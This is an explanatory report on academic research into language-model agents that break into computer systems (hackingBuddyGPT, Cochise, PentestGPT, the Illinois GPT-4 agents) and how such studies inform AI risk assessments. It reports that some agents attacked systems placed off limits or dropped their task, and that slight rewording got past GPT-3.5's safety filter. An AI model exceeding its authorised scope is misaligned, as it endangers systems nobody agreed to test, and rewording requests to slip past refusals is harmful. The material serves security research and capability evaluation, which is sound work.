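# Academic research on language-model hacking agents and its use in AI risk assessments

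## Exploitation agents and three ways research can influence risk assessment

An exploitation agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, and whose task is to break into a computer system. University researchers began publishing such agents in 2023. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts 81 papers on these agents and closely related work, including two from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. About 42% of the 81 are preprints, papers posted online without waiting for peer review, as is the survey itself. The best-known examples are two 2024 preprints from the University of Illinois, in which agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 broke into websites and exploited known software flaws.

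Over the same years, AI companies and governments were testing whether new models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Their tests often resemble the academic ones, and their documents sometimes cite the academic papers, but whether the papers led to the tests depends on what the papers measured and on what counts as influence.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and penetration tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen official definitions of *vulnerability* in its glossary of security terms. Most describe a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that an attacker could exploit. An exploit is a program or series of actions that uses one such weakness to obtain something the system should refuse, such as another user's data or control of the whole machine.

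Security staff track publicly known flaws through a shared catalogue called the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, each vulnerability has one record, which partner organisations around the world assign and publish, so that engineers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The record typically appears after the software's maker has released a fix, but many organisations install fixes late. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is already public but still unpatched on the system under attack. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Some papers on agents use "zero-day" more loosely, for any flaw that the researchers did not describe to the agent, even one that the maker repaired long ago. A high score on "zero-days" in this loose sense does not mean that the agent found a previously unknown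 flaw.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. NIST's 2008 technical guide to security testing divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery, testers map the machines and services and compare them with lists of known flaws, which they then try to exploit in the attack phase. A successful exploit often gives only partial access or more knowledge of the network, so the testers return to discovery from their new position and repeat the process. Most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one would. The guide calls the work labour-intensive and suggests that once a year may be often enough, given the cost and the risk of damage. Defenders therefore have good reason to automate it, but an automated tester would be just as useful to attackers.

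### One turn of the loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model, turns that text into actions. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with four parts: a base model, a prompt, an agent framework and a set of tools. The agent took 91 lines of code. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attack agents, instead divides them into model, perception, memory, planning and actions. The agent's cycle is much the same under either division.

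Suppose the agent's job is to get into a web server on a test machine. The control code sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of everything so far, ending with the page the server returned to the last request. The model writes a few lines of reasoning (the page is a login form, and the software looks out of date) followed by a command. The control code extracts the command from the text, runs it, and adds the output, such as an error message, a list of files or another page, to the record. Then it calls the model again with the longer record. This loop runs without human intervention until the agent reports success, gives up, or reaches a limit on time or money.

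The model processes far more text than it produces in this arrangement. An average run in the one-day experiment used about 347,000 input tokens (fragments of words) and about 1,700 output tokens. During long attacks, the record fills with outdated output until the model's reasoning suffers, which He and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck of the single-agent systems of 2023 and 2024. Later designs split the job among several agents, each with a shorter record. A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and a poor scaffold can make the model seem less capable than it is.

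### Four kinds of task

The papers test at least four different things under the name of hacking, and headlines tend to run them together.

The oldest format is the capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, in which solving a puzzle reveals a secret string, the flag, that proves success. CTF puzzles suit automated testing because a program can check the string and the target can run in a sealed environment. But the puzzle's author has already done much of the attacker's work by supplying an isolated target that is known in advance, certainly contains a flaw, and has nobody defending it. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), an evaluation of ten models on ten such challenges, notes that the format leaves out stealth, persistence (keeping access after the first entry), movement to other machines, and any contact with defenders. Solutions to old puzzles also circulate online. He et al. cite a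 study that compared a fixed puzzle set with live competitions and found 71 cases of agents recalling flags from their training data.

Exploiting a flaw in real software, given a description of it, is different from solving a puzzle. Real applications are large and untidy, and nobody designed them to be beaten, so an agent that does well on puzzles may get lost in one. From the description, usually the CVE entry, the agent at least knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is.

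Without the description, the agent has to search the whole application for a flaw before exploiting it. When the Illinois researchers withheld the description, their agent exploited only 7% of the flaws, down from 87%. An agent that can only exploit published flaws endangers organisations that patch late, but one that finds unknown flaws also endangers those that patch promptly.

The last kind of task is an attack on a whole network, which researchers test on practice networks called cyber ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes its ranges as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities arranged into chains of attack. The agent has to take over one machine, learn from it how to reach the next, and keep track of a plan across many turns. Small error rates compound over a long attack. If an attack has 32 steps and the agent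 gets each one right 95% of the time, with no retries, it finishes about 19% of attempts (0.95 to the power of 32). Real agents can retry or look for another route, so this is only an illustration, but the measured gaps between performance on separate tasks and on full attacks have been large. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model solved expert-level CTF tasks 73% of the time, but finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, completing 22 steps on average. PentestEval, a 2025 preprint that He and colleagues discuss, shows a similar drop, with a mean score of 0.41 on the separate stages of an attack and under 6% for fully autonomous agents on complete attacks.

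Newer models have closed much of that gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title, both from OpenAI, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. How far CTF skill carries over to networks therefore depends on the model, and testers must run both tests to find out. Success on simulated networks may also not carry over fully to real ones. Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for their developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had an average success rate of 100% on the firm's network attack challenges but 52% on those about evading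 detection, and that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

### Two ways to count successes

An agent can fail at a task on one attempt and solve it on another, so researchers usually run each task several times. They then report one or both of two figures. Pass at 5 is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five attempts, and the per-run success rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) use pass at 5 in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* because an attack needs to work only once. They also report the per-run rate to understand costs. Their best agent had a pass at 5 of 73.3% and a per-run success rate of 42.7%.

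Two imaginary agents with the same 40% per-run success rate show why the figures diverge. The first has a 40% chance of success on every task, each time it tries. Its chance of failing five times in a row is 0.6 to the power of 5, or about 8%, so its pass at 5 is about 92%. The second solves 40% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, so its pass at 5 is 40%. Pass at 5 estimates how many targets an attacker who keeps trying would compromise. The per-run rate measures how reliable a single attempt is, which is needed to calculate the cost of a success. In the one-day experiment, a run cost $3.52 on average and 40% of runs succeeded, so the average cost per successful exploit was $8.80.

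Using pass at 5 assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. That is true in most test environments, and AISI acknowledges that its own ranges did not penalize actions that would set off alarms. On a network with alert defenders, the first failure might end the attack, and the per-run rate would then be the better guide. Both figures require enough runs to be reliable. He and colleagues cite a study that repeated one attack scenario 100 times per agent and found success rates between 25% and 85%, depending on the model. An agent in the middle of that range is about as likely to fail a single trial as to succeed.

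### Who assesses the risk

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would cause serious harm if misused. The results inform a decision, typically whether to release a model and with what protections, before anyone is harmed. Many AI companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties tested capabilities to safeguards, and they report their test results in a document called a system card when they release a model. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The company gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI said its own results supported the rating, as Constantin reports. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) relates a coding model's results on knowledge questions and CTF tasks to two cyber scenarios in Meta's framework.

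High and low scores carry different weight in such a decision. Beam attempted 50 CTF challenges from Irregular, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats strong performance on them as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model would help real attackers. On that view, a low score offers some reassurance and a high score calls for a harder test. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, and both reports acknowledge limits to that effort. A stronger scaffold would probably have raised Beam's scores, and the Code World Model team had not yet tried malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to bring out offensive behaviour. AISI switched off the GPT-6 models' cyber safeguards for a related reason. It wanted to measure what the models can do, including tasks the public versions might refuse.

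The second group of assessors is government institutes, including AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The two institutes worked together on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It includes a benchmark that gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete exploit. The International AI Safety Report, the main example of an international expert report, summarises published evidence for governments and runs no tests of its own, so it gives academic papers their most direct route into risk assessments.

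All these assessors face saturation, which happens when models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. AISI warned in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing the strongest models. AISI's replacement, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time the institute tried them on it. When tests saturate this quickly, assessors need new ones, and universities are one source.

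### Citation, adoption and agenda-setting

The weakest form of influence is citation, where a policy document or system card mentions a paper. A reference list shows that a paper was cited, but is weak evidence that it affected a decision. The writers may have added the reference after deciding what to do, or because a sentence seemed to need one. Nor does a citation guarantee that they read the paper carefully. For example, He and colleagues write that all 15 flaws in the Illinois one-day experiment became public after the model's training data ended, while Fang and colleagues put the number at 11. Still, a paper cited alone for a specific claim about risk has had more influence than one of six cited for a general remark.

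Adoption means that other people run the test. The evidence is a score on the named test in a system card or an institute's report, preferably with the same tasks and scoring method, since a different task selection or scaffold makes it a different measurement. Adoption shows that somebody found the work useful, but it does not show whether the work changed anyone's mind. A company that had already decided to test for hacking might use a university's test simply because it is public and easy to score.

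Agenda-setting is the strongest claim, because it means that testers did something they would not have done without the research, such as adding a category of test, moving a threshold or giving up a method. Dates can rule out some claims of this kind. AISI says that it has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, so the Illinois preprints of 2024 cannot have started that programme, although they could have altered its course. But a test that closely follows a paper was not necessarily prompted by it, since the release of a powerful new model may lead academics and companies to run the same experiment within months of each other. Better evidence would be a statement from the testers that a paper prompted a change, or successive versions of a framework in which the change appears with the paper as its stated reason. A new official test that copied an unusual feature of an academic one would also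 be some evidence, unless the same people had worked on both. Companies seldom publish their internal discussions, so the lack of such a record is only weak evidence that a paper had no effect.

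## Language models as assistants to penetration testers: the Vienna group and PentestGPT

Academic research on exploitation agents began as an attempt to help penetration testers. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Getting pwn'd by AI*, asked how far language models could automate security testing. Both worked at TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, and Happe had more than ten years' experience as a penetration tester. Their five-page paper went online in July 2023 and appeared that December at ESEC/FSE, a software-engineering conference.

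### The search for a sparring partner

Happe and Cito start from a shortage of security staff. They cite a 2022 industry study in which the workforce had grown by 11.1% in a year while the shortage had grown by 26.2%. The shortage has kept growing since, and their 2025 preprint, *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, gives an estimate of 4.7 million people.

Their other motive came from interviews with working penetration testers, who said they needed "sparring partners", meaning colleagues who suggest another approach when a tester is stuck. The researchers thought a model might fill that role. This would leave a human in charge, which they expected to reduce the ethical problems, and it might help to train novices.

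A penetration tester's assistant only has to be right often enough to be worth consulting, and risk assessors are interested in a different question. But one of the two experiments in the 2023 paper ran without a human in the loop, so it is also relevant to risk assessment.

The experiment on planning used AgentGPT and AutoGPT, two early programs that split a goal into smaller tasks and pass them to a model. Happe and Cito asked AgentGPT how to gain full control of a company network, and it returned a list of attacks that testers commonly use. They then had AutoGPT plan an external test of a real company, with the company's permission. AutoGPT read the company's website and picked out employees an attacker might target with deceptive emails, but it declined to scan the network or send any emails. Happe and Cito found both plans realistic and feasible, but didn't score them against plans written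 by humans.

For the other experiment, they wrote a short script that connected GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine. Its prompt described the model as an ordinary user who wanted to become root, the account with full control of a Linux system. The script ran the model's commands in a loop, without human approval, and after each one prompted the model to identify weaknesses the output revealed.

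The script routinely gained root. Happe and Cito repeated the experiment tens of times but give no success rate. The commands and their order changed from run to run, and the findings converged only over long runs or when the researchers pooled several runs. GPT-3.5 also tended to fixate on one aspect of the machine. Sometimes it searched for programs with special privileges and then didn't use the results, which Happe and Cito took as a sign that either the script or the model could not plan over several steps. They thought the model was matching patterns without a deeper understanding of Linux, but still found it "eerie" to watch such a simple loop take over a machine.

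Happe and Cito also noted that GPT-3.5's safety filter seldom blocked their requests, and that small changes of wording made refusals rarer still. The same script could have attacked a real system. They compared it to open-source attack tools, which penetration testers and criminals both use, and doubted that anyone could contain the technique. People can run some models on their own computers, without a provider's filters, and Happe and Cito estimated that an attacker could adapt such a model for less than $1,000. They concluded that attackers would use language models and that defenders had to prepare. A paper about helping testers thus already contained a claim about risk, though its evidence came from one old model and one practice machine.

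### Twelve machines with one flaw each

That practice machine had several flaws, and the model kept exploiting the same easy ones, as Happe and Cito explain in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025). For their next study, *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), Happe, Kaplan and Cito built twelve Linux machines with exactly one flaw each. The flaws included misconfigured privileges, exposed or weak passwords, and insecure scheduled jobs. The paper first appeared as a preprint in October 2023. A journal accepted it two years later, by which time it covered newer models.

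The agent, hackingBuddyGPT, again ran one model in a loop. At each step the model could run a command or try a password, and it had 60 steps to become root. In the basic version, the prompt contained the raw record of earlier commands and their output, cut to fit the model's context limit. In another version, the prompt instead contained a short list of known facts, which the model rewrote after every command. Some runs also included a hint about the kind of flaw to look for, to imitate a human tester giving directions.

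For comparison, a professional with seven years' experience attacked the same machines, with about five minutes for each, and then retried the unsolved ones with the hints. The researchers also ran two conventional attack tools, the better of which solved two machines.

| Attacker | Machines solved without hints (of 12) | Machines solved with hints (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | 9 | 11 |
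| GPT-4-Turbo, list of facts | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, raw record | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, raw record | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B, raw record | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B, raw record | 0 | 2 |

Happe and colleagues call GPT-4-Turbo's performance comparable to the professional's. The evidence for this is limited, because they tested one human and ran each configuration once, and each machine is worth eight percentage points. The human also recognised a password from an earlier machine, which distorted one of the results. The hints were uneven too, since most named only a type of flaw, but those for the scheduled jobs named the file or folder to look at.

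The effect of the list of facts is more interesting because the model was the same in both versions. With the list, GPT-4-Turbo went from four machines to eight, apparently because it used the list to note possible attacks as well as facts. The weaker models gained nothing from it. GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed at two, and the larger Llama model fell from three to one. Giving GPT-4-Turbo a large collection of hacking notes added little, so it does not seem to have lacked knowledge.

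Other weaknesses appear in the logs. Models displayed a root password but didn't try it, repeated commands that had already failed, and ignored error messages. Scheduled jobs were especially hard because the attacker has to prepare something, wait, and come back. In one run, GPT-4-Turbo did the preparation, checked too early, and spent its remaining steps elsewhere. The human did nearly the opposite, running fewer commands and spending more time reading the output, but had more trouble with command syntax. This gives some support to the sparring-partner idea, since the human and the models had complementary strengths.

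At July 2025 prices, GPT-4-Turbo with the list of facts cost $1.54 per solved machine, or $0.79 with hints, compared with $5.89 in wages for the professional. No safety filter interfered with any run.

### From single machines to a company network

Many company networks rely on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and their permissions, so an attacker who controls it controls the network. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) tested an agent on Game of Active Directory, a free practice network with five Windows servers in three domains, or separately administered parts. Programs on the network imitate ordinary users. The agent started with a machine inside the network, as in a common kind of penetration test that assumes an intruder has already got past the outer defences.

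Their agent, Cochise, divides the work between two models. A planner, OpenAI's o1, keeps a nested to-do list, an idea from PentestGPT, of what the agent has tried and found. It chooses a task and passes it to an executor, GPT-4o, with any information the task needs, such as a user's password. The executor runs commands until it has finished the task, and the planner updates the list from the results. The prompt listed the addresses the agent could attack and included an instruction not to guess passwords against live accounts. The agent was run six times, for up to two hours each. Three security experts read the logs to count compromised accounts and find leads the agent had neglected.

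The practice network is public, so a model might have seen its solution in training. Happe and Cito looked for steps that made sense only if the model already knew the solution, such as using a password it had not yet found, and saw none. This check would catch an obvious shortcut, but it could miss a model that knew roughly where to look and still worked through the steps of finding the flaw.

Cochise compromised accounts without human help, but it took different routes through the same network on different runs. Happe and Cito later described the models as capable but unreliable. They reported running costs of $0.10 to $11.64, depending on the model. They also found that some models attacked systems that the instructions had placed off limits, and that one dropped its task for an unrelated one. This is a serious defect for a company that wants to test its own network, because an agent that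 ignores its instructions could damage systems that nobody had agreed to test. The study appeared in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in September 2025. A replication report with the same main title, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, followed in 2026.

Newer models did far better on the same network. In *Cochise*, a paper for the software-engineering conference ASE, Happe and Cito (2026) describe a version of the agent with only 630 lines of code. They ran it five times with each of two models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Every run took over at least one of the three domains, and three of each model's five runs took over all three. Gemini cost $0.11 per compromised account and Claude $0.74. Happe and Cito call the improvement since their earlier study "especially concerning" and judge the practice network to be close to saturation,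 about a year and a half after they first used it.

### PentestGPT and the problem of memory

PentestGPT has a human operator at the keyboard. A team led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) posted the paper as a preprint in August 2023 and published it at USENIX Security 2024, a major computer-security conference. They too wanted to reduce the labour of penetration testing, but they began by measuring where language models failed on their own.

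The PentestGPT researchers chose 13 practice machines from two training platforms (seven easy, four medium and two hard) and divided the attacks on them into 182 sub-tasks. Three certified testers attempted the machines to check the division. A human expert then carried out whatever the model proposed and reported the results back to it, with instructions not to correct even obvious mistakes. GPT-4 broke into five of the 13 machines and completed 95 sub-tasks (52%). Google's Bard broke into two machines and completed 50 sub-tasks, and GPT-3.5 broke into one and completed 42. No model broke into a hard machine.

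The models handled common tools and single steps well. Their most frequent failure, in 74 of 195 unsuccessful trials, was losing track of what they had already found. A model's input can hold only a limited amount of text, so early discoveries dropped out of long conversations. The models also favoured whatever had come up most recently, and pursued one service on the target while neglecting the rest. This makes it hard to complete an attack that depends on combining an early clue with a later one.

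PentestGPT spreads the work over three modules, each with its own conversation:

- The reasoning module acts as the team leader. It maintains the "pentesting task tree", the nested list that Cochise later borrowed, and picks the most promising next task.
- The generation module turns that task into detailed steps for the user to carry out.
- The parsing module shortens tool output, web pages and source code before they reach the reasoning module.

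The tree counters forgetting by keeping the state of the whole test in a compact form that goes back into the prompt. After each update, a check confirms that only the lowest-level entries have changed, which catches cases where the model has rewritten the history of the test.

According to Deng and colleagues, PentestGPT completed 228.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5 alone and 58.6% more than GPT-4 alone. The first figure is so high in large part because GPT-3.5 completed only 42 of the 182 sub-tasks, compared with PentestGPT's 138. The gain over GPT-4 better shows what the modules add. In a further trial, PentestGPT solved four of ten machines then in use on one of the platforms, for $131.50 in total. It also came 24th of 248 teams in a CTF competition.

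PentestGPT's users can revise the task tree when they disagree with it, and Happe and colleagues note that users could also correct the model's commands. In *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues point to a demonstration in which the person using PentestGPT worked out unaided that a firewall was blocking a tool. They conclude that human intelligence contributed to PentestGPT's success, but that nobody knew how much. This hardly matters to a tester choosing an assistant, because the tester will be there anyway, but it is a real weakness when the results are used to measure the model.

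Some of the PentestGPT team later reassessed their design in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared five agents, including PentestGPT and Cochise, on the same tasks. The agents solved between 27% and 39% of 104 web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. PentestGPT rose from 27% to 42%. The researchers infer that many scaffold features, including PentestGPT's summaries, made up for limits of 2023 models and lose their value as models improve. But forgetting still accounted for 18% of the 200 failed runs they analysed, and failures that better tools could not fix became more common as attacks grew longer.

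Their remedy, PentestGPT v2, estimates how difficult each line of attack is and abandons those that look hopeless. It took control of 12 of the 13 original machines and four of the five servers in Game of Active Directory. In their tests, the older Cochise reached at most two of the servers, and it reached two with Gemini 3 Flash. With the same model, Happe and Cito's newer version took all three domains in three of five runs. The two teams ran different versions and counted different things, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, someone who saw only the lower score would have judged the model's abilities very differently.

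### What weakens the experiments

By 2025 there were enough of these studies for Happe and Cito to review how researchers conducted them. Their preprint covers 19 papers and 18 prototypes, including their own and PentestGPT.

Many of the test targets came from CTF competitions or training courses, and some include code-breaking or forensics puzzles that penetration testers rarely face at work. Game of Active Directory resembles a company network, but no complete list of its flaws exists, so researchers can count the accounts an agent compromised but not the share of flaws it found. Other researchers often cannot repeat the tests. Of six benchmarks that research teams had built themselves, only the Vienna group's was public. Happe and colleagues make a related complaint about the papers from the Illinois group, which withheld its prompts and code for safety reasons.

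Comparisons between agents are also unreliable. Five papers used PentestGPT as a baseline, but its results depend partly on the person operating it. The papers that reported their number of runs did between one and six per model. Happe and Cito recommend at least five, but *LLMs as Hackers* did only one.

All the papers reported whether the agent succeeded, but only six of the 18 prototypes came with a measure of partial progress. Such measures can mislead when the list of steps comes from a published solution, because an agent that finds another way in, or uses a newer tool, may get no credit. The reviewers advise defining each step by its result instead of by the command used. PentestGPT took its 182 sub-tasks from published solutions, but adjusted them after the three testers had found alternative routes.

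Models may also have seen the test material in training, so several teams used only flaws published after a model's training data ended. Happe and Cito object that details of a flaw can circulate before its official publication, and that the rule excludes old flaws, which are still common in company networks. They would prefer researchers to change the names, passwords and file locations each time they set up a test, and to plant distinctive markers that make it easier to detect whether a model has trained on the material.

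None of the test environments contained an active defender either. Real exploits sometimes crash their target, and a wrong password can lock an account and permanently close off a route. Removing such accidents makes a benchmark easier to repeat but less like a real attack. In their other 2025 review, Happe and Cito apply this point to capability evaluations in general, warning that success on artificial targets may not predict real-world impact well, which is a problem for risk assessors as much as for people who build testing tools.

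### Who took up the work

Other researchers quickly took up PentestGPT. All the other papers in the 2025 review of experiments cite both *Getting pwn'd by AI* and PentestGPT, and several borrowed PentestGPT's task tree or its separation of planning from execution. PentestGPT also attracted practitioners. Its code received more than 6,200 stars, a form of bookmark, in nine months on the software-sharing site GitHub, and Deng and colleagues list Amazon's cloud business AWS, Huawei and ByteDance among their industry partners.

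Later researchers have tended to class PentestGPT as an aid to human operators. Deng and colleagues now call the original a copilot, and Isozaki and colleagues treat it as evidence that testing with AI still needs people. This description fits the Vienna group's work less well. The group wrote of sparring partners, but its 2023 script chose and ran its own commands, and the group counts it as the first autonomous agent in this line of research.

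Neither group mentions a government assessment or an AI company's test of a new model when describing who has used its work. Happe and Cito write that they cannot yet report any use of the 2026 version of Cochise by independent researchers, and for the earlier version they name only PentestGPT's comparison. AWS, Huawei and ByteDance may well have used PentestGPT to examine their own systems, but that kind of partnership isn't evidence that they used it to decide whether a model was safe to release. On the public record, both projects have influenced only other researchers and professional penetration testers.

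## GPT-4 agents at the University of Illinois: websites and known vulnerabilities

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign built hacking agents as a warning. Kang had been working to make machine learning easier for scientists and analysts to use. He turned to security because, he said, ChatGPT was clearly going to be "a big deal for nonexperts" (Adams, 2024, *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*).

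The group posted three preprints in 2024: one on practice websites in February, one on published flaws in real software in April, and one on teams of agents in June. The first two, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy partly funded, remain preprints. A revised version of the third appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational-linguistics conference.

All three papers end by urging model providers to think carefully about how they deploy their models. The website paper applies this to open models as well as commercial ones. Kang suggested a "two-tiered approach", in which the public would get a limited model and approved developers a less restricted one. The Register reported in April 2024 that Kang hoped the work would encourage people to install security updates promptly and doubted that hiding information about flaws would keep anyone safe. By May, Kang had talked to policymakers and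 congressional staff and hoped the research would inform their decisions.

The group disclosed its findings to OpenAI. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was always working to make its systems harder to abuse. It also asked them not to publish the prompts from the one-day paper, and later asked them to keep the agents in the teams paper confidential.

### Fifteen practice websites

For the website paper, Fang and colleagues set up 15 flaws on working websites in a sealed environment. Each flaw came with a goal, such as stealing private user data, and the agent had ten minutes to reach it. The flaws allowed well-known types of web attack, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a form and the site's database runs them, and cross-site scripting, in which the attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. The researchers told the agent to hack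 the site but didn't say which flaw to look for.

The agent had a browser, a terminal and a Python interpreter, and could read six public documents about web hacking, none of which contained instructions for the test sites. In early trials, agents had given up on promising ideas or kept pursuing hopeless ones. The researchers therefore wrote a detailed prompt that encouraged the model to be creative, follow a promising approach to the end, and try something else if it failed. OpenAI's service did not block the attacks.

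With GPT-4, the agent exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) at least once in five attempts and succeeded in 32 of 75 runs (42.7%). Its success depended heavily on how hard the researchers had rated the flaw.

| Difficulty | Flaws exploited at least once | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 of 4 | 17 of 20 |
| Medium | 5 of 6 | 13 of 30 |
| Hard | 2 of 5 | 2 of 25 |

GPT-4 succeeded every time on two of the easy flaws. Fang and colleagues suspect that its training data contained many examples of both, because teachers often use these attacks to demonstrate web hacking. One of GPT-4's two successes on hard flaws was a "blind" SQL injection, in which the site returns almost no feedback and the agent has to work out the structure of the database before it can steal data.

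GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open models exploited none. Many of the open models could not use the tools properly. The best of them, the small OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time but could not adjust it to the site's responses. The researchers expected further training to fix this, so they did not assume that open models would keep failing.

The researchers also removed parts of the scaffold to see which mattered. When they removed either the documents or the detailed prompt, GPT-4 exploited none of the hard flaws and few of the medium ones. Removing the documents hurt its performance more. With both removed, its pass at 5 fell to 13%, or two flaws, close to GPT-3.5's result.

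Fang and colleagues then ran the agent on about 50 live websites that looked old and poorly maintained. This seems to conflict with their statement that they used sealed test sites to avoid affecting real systems. The agent found one cross-site scripting flaw, on a site that held no personal information, and the researchers could not find the owner to report it. The agent's success rate cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many of the sites had flaws. The researchers call their results the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models, but by their own account the flaw on the live site caused no harm.

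An average run cost $4.19, which the researchers divided by the 42.7% success rate to get $9.81 per hacked website. They estimated that a human analyst would cost about $80, assuming five 20-minute attempts at $50 an hour. The $9.81 figure averages over very different targets. At $4.19 per run, the two successes on hard flaws cost about $52 each, and the failed attempts on the four flaws that the agent never exploited cost $84 in total.

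### Fifteen published flaws

The one-day paper used known flaws in real programs, because results on practice websites are weak evidence about real software. Fang and colleagues took 14 flaws from the CVE catalogue. The other came from a 2017 academic study and was an attack that exploits the timing of database operations. Thieves had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers could include only open-source software they could reinstall in its vulnerable form. Eight of the 15 flaws had a severity rating of high or critical.

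The agent was similar to the one in the website paper, but it could read the CVE description of the flaw and search the web. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five attempts (86.7%), and 40% of its runs succeeded. GPT-3.5 and the same eight open models exploited none. Two conventional security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, although the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws. The Register noted that the researchers did not test GPT-4's main commercial rivals, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because they did not have access to them.

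Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The agent exploited nine of those and all four of the older ones, so memory from training cannot explain most of the score. One of the two flaws it failed to exploit was in a web application whose menus it could not navigate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which the researchers thought might have confused the agent because its prompt was in English.

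When Fang and colleagues withheld the CVE descriptions, the agent exploited one of the 15 flaws. They conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, but their figures suggest that exploitation also became harder without the descriptions. The agent identified the right flaw in five cases but failed to exploit four of them. They also report that it identified 55.6% of the flaws published after GPT-4's training, which matches five out of nine but no whole number out of 11.

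Judging from the logs, one reason for the drop was that, without a description, the agent would list several possible kinds of attack, choose a wrong one, and keep trying variations of it instead of moving on to the others. It took almost as many actions without a description as with one, 21 on average compared with 24. The researchers suggested adding a planner and helper agents, which they tried in the teams paper.

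### The cost of an exploit and the margin of error

The agent ran five times on each of 15 flaws, and the 75 runs cost $264 at $3.52 each. It succeeded in 40 percent of them, or 30 runs, so each successful exploit cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues assume that a human expert would need half an hour per flaw at $50 an hour, or $25, which would be about 2.8 times the agent's cost.

The agent's 30 successes covered only 13 different flaws, so the $264 comes to about $20 per flaw, which is much closer to the human figure. An attacker who stopped after the first success on each target would pay less than that. The half-hour allowed for a human expert is also a rough guess. If an expert needed only ten minutes, the human cost would be about $8.33 and the agent would not be cheaper. The comparison leaves out the work of building the agent and of checking by hand whether each attack had succeeded.

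Without the CVE description, the agent looks much more expensive. It exploited one flaw in five attempts, so between one and five of its 75 runs succeeded. If a run cost about the same as before, each success cost between $53 and $264. A human would also need more time, because they would first have to find the flaw. Kang's argument about cost depends less on the exact price than on scale, since anyone with a budget can run a thousand copies of an agent at once but cannot easily hire a thousand experts.

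The 86.7% figure is imprecise because it rests on 15 flaws, of which the agent exploited 13. A 95% confidence interval, using Wilson's method for small samples, runs from about 62% to 96%, so the agent might fail on more than a third of similar flaws or on very few. An agent with a true success rate of 62% would still exploit 13 or more of 15 flaws about 4% of the time.

The same calculation gives a range of about 1% to 30% for one success in 15. This does not overlap with the range for the agent that had the descriptions, so the drop from 87% to 7% is too large to attribute to the small sample. The website paper's 11 successes out of 15 give a range of about 48% to 89%, which does overlap with that agent's range, so these scores don't show whether real one-day flaws were easier for GPT-4 than practice websites.

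These intervals also assume that the 15 flaws are a random sample of some larger group. But the researchers used the flaws they could find, reinstall and trigger, and software that is easy to set up for an experiment may well be easier to attack.

### A planner and six specialists

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues divided the job of attacking a website among several GPT-4 agents. A planner explores the website and decides which pages to attack and how. It passes instructions to a manager, which chooses among six specialists. Four each handle one class of web attack, one operates the ZAP scanner, and one is a generalist. Each specialist has its own prompt and five or six documents on its subject. When a specialist finishes, the manager reads the result and can send the same specialist back with more detailed instructions or try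 another.

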